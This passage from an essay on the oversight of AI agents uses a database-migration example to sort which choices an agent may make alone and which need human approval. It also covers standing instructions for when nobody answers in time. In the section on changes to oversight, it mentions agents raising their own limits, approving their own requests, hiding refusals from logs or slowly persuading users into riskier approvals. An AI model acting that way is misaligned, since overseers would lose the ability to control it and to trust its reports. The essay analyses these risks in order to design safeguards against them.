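A firm should ask a person to approve an agent's action only after it has reduced the danger in other ways, such as by keeping a tested backup. If the person still has to decide, they need facts that don't come from the agent.

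In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. Mitchell and colleagues use the case to argue for human control. People did discover the error, but they did so by comparing different warning systems. Someone who had only the faulty display would have had nothing to compare it with, and a manager who has only the agent's summary is similarly limited.

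This reason could weaken for particular actions. If agents had a long record of handling one kind of deletion well, and independent tests supported that record, the firm might reasonably stop requiring human approval for it.

Some actions become irreversible gradually. When the agent connects the order system to the new database, the firm can switch back a minute later without losing anything. By noon, customers have placed hundreds of orders, and switching back would lose them unless somebody copied them to the old database. The agent could make the switch alone if the firm had tested how to reverse it, but a person should confirm the switch before the first real order arrives.

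### Actions affecting people who did not agree

A manager can accept a risk for her firm, but she can't consent on behalf of its customers. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent with access to phone conversations and social media, which could publish intimate information without the consent of the people involved. The user may have agreed to give the agent that access, but the people she spoke to did not, and improving the agent wouldn't change that.

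Taken literally, this would stop nearly all work. Booking the last table at a restaurant affects whoever wanted it next, and nobody thinks the agent should ask them. A decision needs a person when its effect on someone's money, privacy, safety or access to a service is substantial and goes beyond what they could reasonably expect. The firm's customers could expect it to move their records to a new database, but not to leave them out or publish their addresses.

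The manager's approval doesn't replace consent where a law or contract requires it. In other cases, the approval at least means that a person considered the effect on the customers and can explain the decision to them.

Suppose the agent plans to send the 200 damaged records to an outside repair service. The customers would benefit, but a company they may never have heard of would receive their details. The manager can approve this if the service already works for the firm and the customers' terms cover this use. If the terms don't cover it, her approval isn't enough, and the firm should ask the customers before sending the records.

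### Changes to the oversight itself

People should keep decisions about an agent's oversight, because an agent that can change its own oversight can take over every other decision the firm meant to keep. It could raise the limit on attempts, approve its own requests or leave refusals out of the log. The firm would also lose the ability to tell whether the agent should have more freedom. These reasons still apply as agents improve, because people need working oversight to confirm the improvement.

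Feng and colleagues ask how to stop an agent with goals contrary to its user's from slowly persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. In their 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. For example, if a developer trained its next model on users' approvals, including careless ones, the model could learn to treat dangerous actions as acceptable.

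People also weaken oversight themselves, for example by turning off permission prompts, so an agent might well propose better rules than its user would choose. The firm can let the agent propose rules, and even let it add a restriction for the rest of a task, as long as the restriction doesn't stop a person from stepping in. But someone other than the agent should approve any loosening of the rules, as in Luo and Leon-Garcia's design. Preferably, the approver should not be the user who is tired of the prompts.

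A change in an agent's tools can weaken oversight even if the rules stay the same. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, because the developer obtained it for different conditions. A firm without certificates can still review the limits it sets on an agent whenever it adds a tool.

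The agent may also combine five similar questions into one message to save the manager time. This changes what she sees, but it is acceptable if she can open all five and answer them separately. If the agent drops the questions it considers unimportant, however, it is deciding what she oversees.

### Choices agents can usually make alone

People have little reason to control a choice that doesn't change the result, the scope or who is affected. The agent can usually choose the order of steps, because it can check which table is ready and the manager rarely cares. Software should enforce the order in the few cases where one step depends on another, for example by requiring the agent to compare the databases before deleting anything. It is less clear who should decide when to notify customers about the move. Sending the notice before or after the copy doesn't affect the records, but an early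 notice may promise a move that then fails.

The agent can also choose which tool to use within scope. It probably knows more about copying tools than the manager does, and the final comparison can catch a tool that changes dates or names. The agent should ask if a tool needs a paid licence or sends records to its maker, because using that tool would exceed the limits on spending or on who may receive the records.

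An agent should need a person's approval to retry an action only when repeating it has further effects. Copying a table again may be harmless, but sending a payment again could pay somebody twice. Limiting the number of attempts and checking whether the work is already done prevent most of these problems. Logging in again is a borderline case, because several failed attempts may lock the account for everyone who uses it.

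Reversible repairs are the hardest of these to delegate, because an agent can be wrong about what it can undo. It should keep the original records and test that it can restore them before it makes many changes. For instance, it could fill in a missing postcode from an older record and mark the change. But if the firm posts invoices on Monday, a person has to check the postcode before then, because correcting the database won't correct a letter that has already been sent.

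### Sorting the midnight options

The same database job contains choices of both kinds:

| Option | Who decides | Main reason | If nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same copy again | The agent, up to a fixed number of attempts | Repeating it does no harm | It carries on |
| Copy the undamaged tables first | The agent, if everything will fit | The result is the same | It carries on |
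| Use another copying tool on the same server | The agent | A separate test checks the result | It carries on |
| Put the damaged records in a separate table and keep the originals | The agent, which reports it | The firm can undo it | It carries on |
| Finish without the damaged records | The manager | It changes the goal and affects customers who didn't agree | Keep the old database and treat the job as unfinished |
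| Choose which customers to copy when space is short | The manager or her boss | It trades customers' interests against each other | Follow a rule set earlier, or stop |
| Use the finance department's storage | The finance department | The storage belongs to them | Don't use it |
| Delete the old table early | The manager, and only with a tested backup | The loss could be large and permanent | Don't delete it |
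| Raise the limit on attempts | Someone who isn't pressing to finish the job | It changes the oversight | Keep the limit |

The agent can make four of the nine choices alone. Those may be enough to finish the job if a retry or another tool solves the problem. Otherwise, the other five choices need a person, and nobody may be available at midnight.

### When nobody can answer in time

The agent should never treat silence as permission. It has three other options, and the right one depends on what the firm prepared and what would happen if the agent waited.

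The database agent can stop safely. To do so, it should finish or undo the table it is working on, leave the old database untouched, and record what it has completed so that the next person can continue without guessing. This is usually the best course on Saturday night, because the firm still has all of Sunday.

The agent can also take a reversible step that leaves the decision open. If it moves the damaged records to a separate table and keeps the originals in place, it can continue with the rest, and the manager can still decide on Sunday whether to repair the damaged ones or leave them out. But if the agent opened the new database to customers without those records, it would have made the decision for her, even if somebody could add them later.

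By early Monday, stopping has a cost as well. The order system should reopen, and every hour of waiting keeps customers out. For this the manager can leave an instruction on Friday:

```
If:      it is 05:00 on Monday and the move isn't complete
And:     the old database passes a test order
Then:    stop copying and reopen the order system
         on the old database
Never:   delete or change the old table to make space
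Tell:    the manager and the person on call
Ends:    Monday 12:00, or earlier if the manager cancels it
```

On Friday she can still ask colleagues what a delay would cost. She also accepts that new orders will go into the old database, leaving the partial copy out of date, and that the firm will have to update it or repeat the move.

An instruction like this can go wrong because the manager has to decide without knowing what will happen. AWS makes the same point about standing permissions, where a person makes the judgement when she grants the permission rather than when the agent acts. It would exclude higher-risk operations or require people to confirm them again at set intervals. The conditions should therefore be testable by software, such as whether a test order succeeds. If the test fails, the instruction no longer applies and the agent should call whoever is on duty. An instruction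 such as "Do whatever seems sensible" would leave the agent to make the decision that the manager was trying to keep.

In some tasks, an agent can't safely stop and wait for a person to decide. Pilots face the same problem when two aircraft are about to collide, so they have a standing instruction to follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. A firm that gives an agent such a task should prepare a similar instruction in advance or keep someone on duty who can answer in time. If it can do neither, it shouldn't start the agent on that task.
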